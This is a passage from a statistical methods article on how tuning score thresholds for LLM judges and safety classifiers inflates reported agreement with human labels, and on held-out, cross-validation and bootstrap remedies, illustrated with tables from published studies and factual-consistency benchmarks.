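| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.97 | 1 point |

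These estimates of inflation are rough, especially for Llama, whose result depends on three errors in 200 texts. They are small compared with the gaps of 8.5 and 10 points between the classifiers, so the inflation probably doesn't affect the ranking. If two classifiers had been two points apart, the same amount of inflation could have changed their order.

Kezins and colleagues also give a "pessimistic" threshold for each classifier, equal to the lowest score among the 100 harmful texts, so recall on those texts is 1 by construction. For BERT, this lowers the threshold from 0.48 to 0.13, where it also flags 59 of the 100 benign texts. The perfect recall won't fully carry over to new texts. A new harmful text of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the order of scores, so it has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring lowest and falling below the threshold, and about 1% of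 such texts should get through on average. The researchers say the guarantee covers only the observed data, and in a larger collection of 10,000 harmful texts, they found some that scored between 0.002 and 0.070, below every classifier's pessimistic threshold.

### The case for tuning, and the reply

Researchers have a good reason to tune the threshold. A fixed threshold favors judges whose scores happen to suit it, which has little to do with how well they tell positives from negatives. Lyu and Thompson's judges differed so widely in how many answers they accepted at one threshold that it would be a poor basis for ranking them.

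Smaller mismatches also affect comparisons. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) compares LLM marks with official yes-or-no labels, counting an average score of 3.0 or more as a yes. In the table, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Model | AUC | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
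|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.909 | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.589 |
| DeepSeek | 0.900 | 0.673 | 0.708 | 0.583 |
| Qianwen | 0.872 | 0.740 | 0.500 | 0.494 |

GPT's precision and recall are equal, so at 3.0 it gives as many yes labels as the officials did. Qianwen gives 68% as many (recall of 0.500 divided by precision of 0.740). Qianwen ranks answers slightly less well than GPT, but its threshold also looks too high, and lowering it would probably narrow the gap in kappa.

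In *SESR-Eval* (2025), LLMs rated on a scale of 1 to 7 whether studies belonged in various software engineering reviews, and the threshold was mostly the middle of the scale. F1 ranged from 0.07 to 0.92 across the reviews. For some reviews, accepting studies with the lowest ratings would clearly have raised F1, so the midpoint results alone understate how well the LLMs can perform.

All of this is a reason to tune the threshold, but not to measure agreement on the tuning set. *DWT-Fusion* (2026), a method for detecting text written by LLMs, sets a threshold for each data set using 30% of the texts and reports every result on the other 70%. Its labels record who wrote each text and involve no human judgement, but the procedure would be the same for human labels. The researchers get a suitable threshold, and their results aren't inflated by how well it happens to fit the texts used to choose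 it.

Researchers can also pick a threshold from the scores alone. *Towards LLM Accelerated Rapid Reviews for Software Tool Discovery* (2026) averaged two models' probabilities that a paper belonged in the review, sorted 3,233 papers by the result, and put the threshold at the "elbow" where the probability starts to fall quickly. This threshold was 0.90, and it let in 569 papers. The researchers compared the labels with a human consensus afterwards and found a kappa of 0.839 and an F1 of 0.921. Because they chose the threshold without using human labels, tuning can't have inflated these figures. The researchers think their papers were unusually easy to separate, which helps to explain the result. On harder material, the elbow may be a bad place to separate positives from negatives. The method also doesn't account for which kind of error is worse.

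Results at a threshold of 0.5 do not understate performance for people who install a safeguard model and leave the threshold there. The tuned figure is relevant only to users who have their own labels to tune with, or whose data resemble the benchmark closely enough to use its threshold. A paper can help both groups by reporting the default and tuned results. It should also treat every judge the same way, because tuning the threshold gives a judge an advantage over one left at its default, partly through luck.

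### Tuning and held-out agreement side by side

A study could measure the inflation most directly by tuning a threshold on LLM scores and then reporting agreement on both the tuning set and a separate test set. No study in text coding, abstract screening, relevance judging or essay grading appears to have published both figures. Careful studies tend to report only the held-out one. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, is about improving the codebook, the written instructions that an LLM follows when it assigns texts to categories. In one application, it used 172 documents to decide on all revisions and 321 others to evaluate them. That gives a fair figure for the revised codebook but doesn't show how much the first 172 documents would have overstated its performance.

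The closest thing to a direct comparison tunes a prompt instead of a threshold. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, to rate from 1 to 5 how faithfully a text reproduced a set of facts. They rated 540 texts themselves and repeatedly adjusted the judge's prompt to match their ratings. They then ran the final prompt with DeepSeek and four alternative judges on the 540 texts and on 108 held-out texts. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

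| Judge | Kappa, tuning sample | Kappa, held-out sample | Exact agreement, tuning | Exact agreement, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

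The four alternatives work as a control group, since nobody adjusted the prompt to their answers. Their kappas changed by less than 0.01 on average, and all four agreed exactly with people more often on the held-out texts, so those texts were no harder in general. Only DeepSeek got clearly worse. Its kappa fell by 0.205, and Kochelka and colleagues suggest that the prompt had overfitted.

That reading is plausible, but the size of the drop is uncertain. A kappa of 0.35 on 108 texts has a standard error of roughly 0.09, so some of the drop may be chance. The drop also doesn't show how much tuning a threshold inflates agreement. Rewriting a prompt, like switching to another judge, can change the label of any text, so it can overfit a sample much more than tuning a threshold can.

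The choice of judge affected the study's main result. Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models describe facts less faithfully when the facts are false. Texts based on false facts scored 0.049 points lower than texts based on true ones with Kimi K3 as the judge, and 0.177 points lower with DeepSeek. If the researchers had kept DeepSeek, they would have reported an effect more than three times as large.

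They chose Kimi K3 because it combined good agreement with a moderate cost, and they also cite its stable kappa on the 108 held-out texts. Since they used these texts to help select the judge, the texts are, strictly speaking, no longer a test set for it. The resulting bias is probably small, because there were only five candidates and the choice rested partly on price.

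## How can held-out data and cross-validation give a fair figure?

An agreement figure is fair if it is measured on labels that weren't used to choose the threshold. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises people who use LLM judges to choose the threshold on one set of data and report the final result on another, or to use a design that accounts for the choice.

If the scorer is frozen, all of these procedures take little compute. The LLM scores each item once and the analyst saves the scores next to the human labels, so even repeating an analysis a thousand times needs no further calls to the model. Human labels are scarce, and the procedures differ mainly in how they divide them between choosing the threshold and measuring agreement.

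### Fixing the threshold in advance

1. Choose a threshold before comparing any scores with human labels. It could be the midpoint of the scale, a cost threshold for a calibrated score, or a value from an earlier project.
2. Write it down.
3. Label every item with it and compute agreement on all the human labels.

The result estimates how well this threshold will agree with people on new items of the same kind. It has no bias from tuning, as the questionnaire samples with a preset threshold showed, and it uses every label for measurement. If accuracy is a and there are n test items, the 95% margin is about

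1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n)

At 85% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 7 percentage points with 100 items and 5 with 200. When half the human labels are yes, the margins for kappa are twice as wide, at 0.14 and 0.10.

The drawback is that the threshold may be bad, as it was for many of Lyu and Thompson's judges. An analyst can safely look at the scores without the human labels before choosing. But an analyst who measures agreement at a threshold of 50, dislikes the result and moves to 60 has tuned the threshold, even with only two tries.

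### Splitting the labels once

1. Divide the labelled items at random into a tuning set and a test set, with the same share of human positives in each.
2. Choose the threshold on the tuning set.
3. Freeze everything, including the model version, the prompt and the threshold.
4. Label the test set and compute agreement once.

The test figure is an unbiased estimate of accuracy for the exact threshold the analyst will use, an advantage over the more complicated methods below. The drawback is a smaller test set. With 200 labels, setting aside half for tuning increases the margin of error from 5 points to 7.

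An even split is rarely best. The earlier two-bell-curve model, with a score good enough for 84% accuracy, gives a rough idea of how much accuracy the analyst loses by tuning on few labels. The margins again assume 85% accuracy.

| Tuning items | Test items | Average accuracy lost by tuning | 95% margin on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 1.5 points | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 100 | 1.0 points | 7.0 points |
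| 150 | 50 | 0.7 points | 9.9 points |

Moving 100 labels from the test set to the tuning set raises accuracy by less than one point but widens the margin of error by four points. For a single threshold, the test set should therefore usually be the larger of the two. The table assumes equal numbers of yes and no labels. If only one item in ten is positive, a tuning set of 50 contains about five positives, which is too few to choose a threshold by F1 or J.

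The result from a single split also depends on which items land on which side. *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* (Smith, Seaman and colleagues, 2014) compared ways of correcting the AUC of medical screening models. Splitting the sample, cross-validating only once and leaving out one case at a time were all biased or less accurate than the alternatives. Repeated cross-validation and the bootstrap were unbiased. Those models had several weights to fit, so splitting the sample did more harm than it does when only a threshold is fitted.

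### K-fold cross-validation

Cross-validation lets every label serve for both purposes, though never at the same time.

1. Divide the items at random into k groups of equal size, called folds, with the same share of positives in each. Five or ten folds are usual.
2. Set one fold aside and choose the threshold on all the others.
3. Use that threshold to label the items in the fold set aside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every fold has had its turn.
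5. Pool the labels from all the folds into one table of true and false positives and negatives, and compute kappa or F1 once from that table.
6. Choose the final threshold on all the data.

Step 6 is reasonable even though nobody has tested the final threshold on unseen items. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* explains that the models built during cross-validation exist only to estimate the error, and that the one to use in future is the one built from all the data. The cross-validated figure describes the method of choosing a threshold, applied to a sample of about this size, and *Estimating misclassification error* warns against reading it as a description of one particular threshold.

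Each threshold in step 2 comes from slightly fewer labels than the final one, so the figure is a little too low. With five folds and 200 labels, each threshold comes from 160 labels. In the two-bell-curve model, this lowers the figure by about 0.1 points of accuracy, which is too small a difference to notice.

The random division into folds also affects the result. *Estimating misclassification error* recommends repeating the whole procedure 10 to 30 times with new folds. This takes seconds if the scores are saved, and the analyst can report the average.

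*Validating the validation* reports simulations in which the standard error across folds considerably understated the real error, so a confidence interval based on it can be too narrow. For accuracy, the formula above with n equal to the total number of items is a better approximation, because the thresholds from different folds are usually similar. For kappa or F1, the analyst can draw new samples of items with replacement and recompute the measure from the pooled labels. Repeating the folds 30 times does not make the interval narrower, since there are still only 200 human labels.

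### Why the labels should be pooled

Many programs compute F1 in each fold and average the results, which can give quite a different figure from computing F1 once on the counts pooled across folds. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, give an example with 1,504 documents, 15 of them positive.

| Fold | Positives | True positives | False positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
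| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 15 | 14 | 19 | 0.58 |

The average of the four F1 scores is 0.69. A third method, which averages precision and recall across the folds and computes F1 from those averages, gives 0.73. All three figures come from the same 1,504 decisions.

To find out which method to trust, Forman and Scholz simulated ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 items a million times, with a classifier whose true F1 was 0.80. Only pooling the results from all the folds gave an almost unbiased estimate. Averaging the fold scores gave an estimate that was too low, because missing one positive in a fold with few positives lowers F1 by more than finding an extra one raises it. Some programs skip folds in which the classifier labels nothing positive, which raises the average because the classifier did badly on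 those folds. The biases grew as positives became rarer.

For accuracy, pooling and averaging give the same answer if the folds are equal in size. For kappa, as for F1, the two can differ, because the agreement expected by chance depends on all the items in the table. Kappa can also be undefined in a small fold, if the people and the LLM both answer no to every item.

Forman and Scholz advise computing AUC separately in each fold because models trained on different folds can put their scores on different scales. A frozen scorer puts all its scores on the same scale, and AUC requires no threshold, so the analyst can compute it once on all the items without folds.

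### Leaving out one item at a time

Leave-one-out cross-validation chooses each threshold using all but one of the labels. The choice can still depend on which single item is left out.

Suppose people labelled 50 items yes and 50 no, and a useless judge gave all 100 the same score. Any threshold then labels everything yes or everything no, and is right half the time. Leave-one-out cross-validation chooses the threshold for each item using the other 99. If the removed item is a yes, 49 yes and 50 no items remain, so the more accurate threshold labels everything no, including the removed item. If the removed item is a no, it gets labelled yes for the same reason. Leave-one-out therefore labels all 100 items wrongly, for an accuracy of 0% and a kappa of −1.

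With an informative score, the same thing happens to items between two tied thresholds. In the earlier example, the shop had ten messages between the thresholds of 65 and 70. If five of them are refund requests, either threshold gets five right, but leave-one-out gets all ten wrong.

Over many random samples this evens out. The shop's leave-one-out figure averages 5.47 correct labels out of ten, the same as the chosen threshold gets on new messages. But in four samples out of five the leave-one-out figure equals the inflated in-sample figure, and in the other it is zero, so the correct average doesn't help someone who has only one sample. The average is also wrong if the analyst deliberately picked equal numbers of yes and no items, since this makes some ties more likely.

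Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) describe the general problem in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. Removing a yes item lowers the share of yes labels among the rest, and removing a no item raises it. Trained models tend to predict close to the average label they have seen, so they lean away from the removed item's label. Logistic regression averaged an AUC of 0.23 on random data, where it should be 0.5.

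Austin and colleagues studied trained models, but their remedies also apply to thresholds. One is to give every fold exactly the same share of positives, which keeps that share constant in the remaining data. Where that is impossible, the analyst can, for each held-out item, remove a random item with the opposite label from the remaining data. Five or ten stratified folds are simpler and avoid most of the problem.

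### When the prompt or model is chosen too

K-fold cross-validation of the threshold gives a fair figure only if nothing else is fitted to the same labels. If an analyst also tries ten prompts, cross-validates each and reports the best result, that figure is again the highest of several noisy estimates and tends to be too high.

Varma and Simon (2006) measured this effect in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*. They generated data sets of 40 samples, 20 in each of two classes, with 6,000 random features unrelated to the class. They tuned two kinds of classifier by choosing the settings with the lowest cross-validated error. That error averaged 37.8% for one kind and 41.7% for the other, although the true error rate of both was 50%. In more than a fifth of the data sets, the estimate was over 20 percentage points too low.

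If k settings are equally good, and their error estimates are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the lowest estimate is too low with probability 1 − (1/2)^k. For ten settings, this is 99.9%.

The remedy is nested cross-validation, which puts the whole search inside the folds. For LLM judges it works like this:

1. List the candidate prompts and models, and score every item with each of them.
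2. Divide the items into folds and set one aside.
3. On the other folds, cross-validate the threshold for each candidate and pick the candidate with the best result. Then choose its threshold on all of those folds.
4. Label the fold set aside with that candidate and threshold.
5. Repeat for every fold, pool the labels and compute agreement once.
6. Run the search in step 3 on all the data to get the final prompt, model and threshold.

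The pooled figure estimates how well this search performs, even if different folds pick different prompts. Scoring 200 items with ten candidate prompts takes 2,000 LLM calls, regardless of the number of folds.

Varma and Simon found that nested cross-validation slightly overestimated the error. It gave 54.2% against a true error of 50.0% on random data, and 35.3% against 32.0% on data with a real difference between the classes. They attributed this to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That can't explain the result on random data, where every classifier is wrong half the time however many samples it learns from. The effect that Austin and colleagues describe is a more likely cause, because the outer loop left out one sample at a time from two classes of exactly 20.

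A common shortcut is to choose the prompt in a "preliminary study" using all the labels, then cross-validate only the later steps. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tested the equivalent shortcut for a conventional classifier on 13 data sets. Choosing the classifier's settings once on all the data made the error rate look lower on every data set, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points.

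These amounts are small, but they can matter in a comparison. Cawley and Talbot also examined a popular protocol that tunes on the first five of many random splits and reuses the typical settings for the rest. On a heart disease data set, it made one classifier look 1.01 points better and another only 0.27. Using the protocol for one classifier but not its rivals was enough to make that classifier look significantly better than two methods that were about as good.

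Nesting matters less when there are few candidates. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* notes that the bias may be negligible if a study compares only a few stable models. An analyst choosing between two prompts, one of which is clearly better, could skip nesting.

Cross-validation is also of little use when a person improves the prompt by reading the errors, because they would have to start afresh for every fold and forget what they learned from the others. A program that searches for prompts can start afresh, but it has to run once per fold, with new LLM calls each time. For prompts revised by hand, a single test set that nobody looks at until the end is more practical.

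### The bootstrap correction

Instead of holding data out, an analyst can estimate the optimism and subtract it.

1. Choose the threshold on all n items and record its in-sample agreement, A.
2. Draw n items from the data with replacement. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Choose a new threshold on this bootstrap sample and record its agreement there, A_boot.
4. Apply the same threshold to the original n items and record the agreement, A_orig.
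5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times and average the differences.

corrected agreement = A − average of (A_boot − A_orig)

*Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* credits this correction to Harrell and notes that it can leave the figure slightly too high. A bootstrap sample contains about 63.2% of the original items, so step 4 tests the threshold partly on items used to choose it.

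By the theory given earlier, the correction removes about 79% of a tuned threshold's optimism if the score is informative, and 71% if it is useless. A bootstrap sample has the chance patterns of the original data plus about as many new ones from the redrawing. Choosing a threshold on it therefore produces as much optimism as choosing one on a fresh sample half the size. With an informative score, halving the sample multiplies the optimism by 2^(2/3), or 1.59. On average, half of this larger optimism comes from the new patterns, and the difference in step 5 measures only that half, which is about 79% of the original optimism. With a useless score, the multiplier is √2, and half of that gives 71%.

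A related method tests the threshold from each bootstrap sample only on the items that sample left out, called the out-of-bag items. Thiele and Hirschfeld (2020) use this method in *cutpointr*, a software package for choosing thresholds, because it tends to give conservative estimates. In their example, 532 people answered a questionnaire on suicidal thoughts, and 36 of them had attempted suicide. Maximising sensitivity plus specificity gave a threshold of 2 on the full data and in 777 of 1,000 bootstrap samples. Because the threshold was this stable, tuning inflated kappa only slightly, from an average of 0.388 on the out-of-bag items to 0.410 on the bootstrap samples.

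Statisticians sometimes mix the two kinds of figure. The 0.632 estimator, as *Evaluating Microarray-based Classifiers* gives it, is

0.368 × in-sample error + 0.632 × out-of-bag error

The mixture is meant to offset the pessimism of the out-of-bag figure, which can be large for a model with many parameters. But a threshold is only one number, and tuning it on a smaller sample makes it only slightly worse, so the mixture brings back more optimism than it should. The table shows each method's average error in reported accuracy, compared with the accuracy that the threshold tuned on all the data would achieve on new items. The figures come from the large-sample theory, applied to 200 items, half of them positive.

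| Method | Good score (84% accuracy) | Useless score |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample | +2.4 points | +4.2 points |
| 0.632 estimator | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| Bootstrap correction | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | −0.1 | 0 |
| Out-of-bag | −0.4 | 0 |

All four methods give far better estimates than the in-sample figure. For a good score, the differences between them are small compared with the standard error of accuracy on 200 items, which is about 2.6 points. Five-fold cross-validation is still the natural default because it has the least bias and is the easiest to explain.

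### Smoothing the curve before taking its peak

The highest point on a jagged agreement curve is often a lucky spike. Smoothing the curve first can give a more stable threshold.

1. Compute agreement at every possible threshold.
2. Fit a smooth curve through these values.
3. Take the threshold at the peak of the smooth curve.
4. Measure agreement at that threshold on items that played no part in steps 1 to 3.

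Thiele and Hirschfeld compared seven ways of finding the threshold with the highest J. They tested three shapes of score distribution, four degrees of separation between the classes and nine sample sizes from 30 to 1,000, with 10,000 samples for each combination. When the scores followed bell curves, fitting those curves to 30 observations located the best threshold about as well as picking the threshold with the highest observed J from 1,000 observations. But this method gave wrong thresholds when the distributions were skewed.

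For skewed scores, two methods did best. One fits a flexible smooth curve and worked well with larger samples and good separation. The other averages the best thresholds from many bootstrap samples and did better with small samples and weak scores. The comparison measured how far each threshold was from the best one, which overstates the practical benefit because agreement can change little around its peak, even for thresholds well away from the best one.

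Smoothing is harder to justify for LLM scores that take few values. If the best threshold is 50 in half the bootstrap samples and 70 in the other half, and no item scores in between, the average threshold of 60 gives the same labels as 70. A smooth curve can also blur a real jump in agreement where many items share a score of 95. Smoothing is better suited to token probabilities with hundreds of distinct values.

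When smoothing is used, the *cutpointr* package picks the threshold from the smoothed curve but calculates sensitivity and specificity from the original data, so those figures are still in-sample. Smoothing makes the choice of threshold depend less on chance, but it doesn't replace a test set.

### A trap in scikit-learn

Python users can tune a threshold with scikit-learn's *TunedThresholdClassifierCV*. By default, it tries 100 thresholds, uses five folds and picks the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy. It reports that threshold and its score, `best_score_`. Users may mistake this score for a fair estimate because the tool's name ends in "CV", for cross-validation.

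For a frozen scorer such as an LLM judge, the `best_score_` from scikit-learn's threshold-tuning tool is in-sample agreement, even though the tool uses cross-validation. In each round, the tool trains the model on four folds and scores the fifth, so that it doesn't choose a threshold from the overconfident scores a model gives to its own training data. It then picks the threshold that does best across all five folds and reports the result at that threshold as `best_score_`, which the scikit-learn documentation describes as "the optimal score of the objective metric". An LLM judge learns nothing from the four folds, so its scores are the same in every round, and `best_score_` is the maximum over 100 thresholds on all the labels.

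The option `cv="prefit"` skips cross-validation and tunes the threshold of an already trained model on all the data the user supplies. The scikit-learn guide warns users never to tune the threshold on the data that trained the model. Someone with an LLM judge can follow this warning, because the LLM never trained on their labels, and still report an inflated figure by measuring agreement on the same labels they used to tune the threshold.

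The solution is to run the whole tool inside an outer cross-validation, or to keep a test set that it never uses. scikit-learn's *Post-hoc tuning the cut-off point of decision function* takes the first approach, running five-fold cross-validation ten times around the tool on a diabetes data set of 768 people.

| Threshold | Balanced accuracy, training folds | Balanced accuracy, test folds |
|---|---|---|
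| Default of 0.5 | 0.733 | 0.724 |
| Tuned | 0.758 | 0.744 |

Tuning the threshold brought a gain of two points on the test folds. The gap between training and test folds was 0.9 points without tuning and 1.4 with it, so about half a point of the gap came from tuning the threshold and the rest from training the model.

### Leaks between tuning and test data

All these procedures assume that the analyst chooses the threshold without any information about the test items. Random splitting doesn't guarantee this if some items are related. Ten messages from one conversation often share a topic and a customer, and a text and its translation are nearly the same item. The analyst should keep each conversation or set of near-duplicates together, on one side of the split or in one fold.

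For a frozen scorer, this leak can inflate agreement only to a limited extent. Even if the test set were an exact copy of the tuning set, the result would only equal the in-sample figure. A trained model could memorise the answers, which could inflate agreement much more.

Related items also make the sample smaller than it looks, and splitting by conversation doesn't solve this. If there are m items in each conversation and the judge's errors within a conversation have a correlation of r, the variance of the accuracy grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 20 conversations of ten messages each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The 200 messages then give only as much information as about 54 independent ones, and the margin of error at 85% accuracy is 9.5 points instead of 5.

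An analyst can also leak test data into tuning. If they rewrite the prompt after reading the test items that the judge got wrong, or copy a few of those items into the prompt as examples, any later test on the same items uses tuning data.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that reusing a test set can inflate measured accuracy even when the set is large. In its experiment, the training and test sets each had 10,000 items, and each item had 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, and measured its accuracy on the same test set. The classifier scored over 63%, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. Neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap would have helped, because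 the analyst had already used the labels to choose the attributes. Keeping every small prompt edit that happens to raise test agreement inflates the reported agreement in the same way.

Dwork and colleagues propose a method called Thresholdout, which puts a program between the analyst and the test set. When the analyst asks for a result, the program compares the training and test figures. If they are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. If they differ by more than a tolerance, it returns the test figure with some random noise added. After too many such differences, it stops returning results.

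Their experiment used a tolerance of four points and 10,000 test items. On 200 items, chance alone can move accuracy by five points, so the tolerance would have to be larger than most improvements to a prompt. With so few labels, counting how often anyone has used the test set and collecting new labels for the final figure is more practical.

### Which procedure suits 50, 200 or 1,000 labels

The estimates below use the same assumptions as the table of splits. The margins for cross-validation are approximate.

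| Labels | Procedure | 95% margin | Average accuracy lost by tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Threshold fixed in advance | 10 points | none |
| 200 | Repeated five-fold cross-validation | 5 points | 0.6 points |
| 1,000 | One split, 300 for tuning and 700 for testing | 2.6 points | 0.5 points |

With 50 labels, a threshold fixed in advance is the best choice if there is a sensible one. Tuning loses about 1.5 points on average, so it helps only if the preset threshold loses more, which is quite possible given how far LLM scores can be from the scale in the prompt. An analyst who tunes should use repeated five-fold cross-validation and present the result as a rough check. If only five of the 50 items are positive, no procedure can give a useful estimate of sensitivity.

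With 200 labels, repeated cross-validation makes the best use of the data if the prompt was final before anyone looked at the labels. If the analyst is comparing a fixed list of prompts, the cross-validation should be nested. If the analyst is still rewriting the prompt, some labels need to be set aside, perhaps 60 for all development and 140 for one final test.

With 1,000 labels, a single split is accurate enough, because cross-validation would reduce the margin of error only from 2.6 points to 2.2. A single split also tests the exact threshold that will be used, is easy for readers to understand, and remains valid even if the work on the tuning set was untidy.

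### What a report should state

A reader needs the following to judge an agreement figure:

- the model version, the prompt and the way the score was produced
- the threshold, the measure it maximises, and the rule for ties
- which labels chose the threshold and which measured agreement, with the number of items and of human positives in each
- how related items were kept together
- how many prompts, models and scales the analysts tried, on which labels, and how often they used the test set
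- the counts of true and false positives and negatives on the test items, from which readers can compute any other measure
- a confidence interval and how the analysts calculated it
- agreement at the default threshold and, in a short table, at the others

If a report also gives in-sample agreement, it should label that figure as in-sample and put it next to the held-out figure. Any study that tunes on one set and tests on another can publish both without extra work.

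## Does a fairly tuned threshold still work on new data?

Suppose the shop chooses a threshold on 200 labelled emails and measures agreement on 500 others. The result contains no optimism, but it describes emails only. If the shop then applies the same threshold to chat messages, agreement can fall for reasons that no test on emails would reveal:

agreement on the tuning set − agreement on the new source = optimism + loss from the change of data

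More email labels would reduce the optimism but not the loss from moving to chats, which can have several causes. The scores may separate refund requests from other messages less well in chats, so that even the best threshold does worse. The best threshold for chats may also be higher or lower than the one tuned on emails. Refund requests may also be rarer in chats, which changes F1 and kappa even if the LLM recognises them equally well.

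Much of the evidence comes from factual-consistency checking, in which a model scores whether a source document supports a text.

### AggreFact: one threshold or several

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine data sets of news summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact. People had judged whether each summary was consistent with its article. The articles came from two collections, CNN/DM and XSum. Every scorer needed a higher threshold on CNN/DM than on XSum. XSum summaries reword their articles more heavily, so even accurate ones tend to get low scores.

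For each scorer, the researchers compared using a separate threshold for each data set with using a single threshold for all of them. They chose both kinds on validation summaries and measured balanced accuracy on test summaries, so tuning on the evaluation data did not inflate either result. On XSum summaries from the newest summarisers, four of the five specialised scorers did 2 to 3 points better with separate thresholds. On CNN/DM, four of the five did better with the single threshold, three of them by 6 points or more.

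Selection loss probably explains part of the CNN/DM result. The validation set had only 459 summaries from the newest summarisers, divided among several data sets, and few of them contained errors. (The comparison is a little uneven, because the result for separate thresholds is a weighted average over data sets.)

### DEEP: thresholds from other data sets

Tuning on each data set's own labels became common practice. Chandler, Surve and Su (2024), in *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)*, objected that users often have no labels for the texts they want to check. They set the threshold for five scorers in three ways: tuned on the test set, tuned on all the other data sets, or placed at the midpoint of the scorer's range. The second and third methods gave substantially lower balanced accuracy than the first.

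In that comparison, the drop from a threshold tuned on the test set to a borrowed one is the sum of the reporting gap, which comes from tuning on the test set, and the misplacement, which comes from the change of data. The XSum test set has 558 summaries, about half of them consistent. By the theory given earlier, its reporting gap should be about 1.3 points of balanced accuracy for a weak score and 2.6 for a useless one.

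AggreFact's results are a fairer starting point because its thresholds came from separate validation labels. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2024) ran the fifth scorer, AlignScore, the same way in *FIZZ*. The table shows balanced accuracy on the XSum test summaries, and neither column is inflated by tuning on the test labels.

| Scorer | Tuned on AggreFact's validation set | Tuned on other data sets | Drop |
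|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 65.0 | 50.9 | 14.1 |
| QuestEval | 59.5 | 51.3 | 8.2 |
| SummaC-ZS | 56.4 | 53.0 | 3.4 |
| QAFactEval | 63.9 | 62.4 | 1.5 |
| AlignScore | 69.6 | 70.2 | −0.6 |

With a borrowed threshold, SummaC-Conv and QuestEval do little better than guessing. The other three changes are within the margin of error of about 4 points. Papers may also run the same scorer with different settings, so the small drops mean little.

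Chandler and colleagues suggest three reasons why the best threshold differs so much between data sets. Most of the scorers average over sentences, so a summary's length may affect its score. The data sets also contain different shares of faulty summaries, and the errors may be harder to find in some than in others. The share of faulty summaries can't be the whole explanation, because changing that share alone doesn't change which threshold gives the best balanced accuracy.

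Their own method combines yes-or-no answers from several LLM prompts, using rules trained on the other data sets. With five prompts, it reached a balanced accuracy between 66% and 79% on the four test sets. These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because each comes from the best of 16 ways of combining the answers, chosen by its result on the test set. Using a single combining method for all four sets would have noticeably lowered only one figure, by 2.4 points.

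### MiniCheck: little change at the midpoint

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a larger benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, which added dialogue summaries, answers to search queries and Wikipedia claims. Instead of tuning a threshold for each data set, the paper set every threshold at the midpoint, so that the results would apply to a checker used without labels. It also reports results with thresholds tuned on validation data, averaged over ten data sets.

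| Scorer | Midpoint | Tuned on validation data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1 | 71.3 | 9.2 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | 69.4 | 2.9 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9 | 70.4 | 2.5 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 72.2 | 1.8 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 0.4 |

*MiniCheck* explains that most checkers give scores near the ends of their range, so moving the threshold relabels few items. If the move relabels at most 4% of the positives and 4% of the negatives, balanced accuracy can change by at most 2 points.

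In both DEEP and MiniCheck, SummaC-Conv depends heavily on its threshold and AlignScore depends on it much less. The threshold seems to matter more overall in DEEP, partly because DEEP includes QuestEval and partly because its main comparison starts from a threshold tuned on the test set, which adds the reporting gap. MiniCheck compares the midpoint with a threshold tuned on separate validation data. That threshold has some selection loss, which makes the gain from tuning look smaller.

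The length of the texts probably matters too. DEEP scored whole summaries, while MiniCheck mostly scored single sentences. When a summary mixes supported and unsupported sentences, its average score often falls in the middle of the scale, where the exact threshold matters most. AlignScore's results fit this explanation. More than half of its average gain from tuning came from the CNN/DM part of the benchmark, where it scores whole summaries of about three sentences. Its balanced accuracy there rose from 52.4 to 62.6. On XSum, tuning lowered it from 71.4 to 69.6.

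Tuning a threshold can't fix scores that separate the labels poorly. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to expert-written questions, none of the tuned scorers got above 59.3. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports an average of 77.6 for a newer LLM, Qwen3-32B, on an 11-dataset version of the benchmark, but only 60.2 on ExpertQA.

### The same midpoint, different errors

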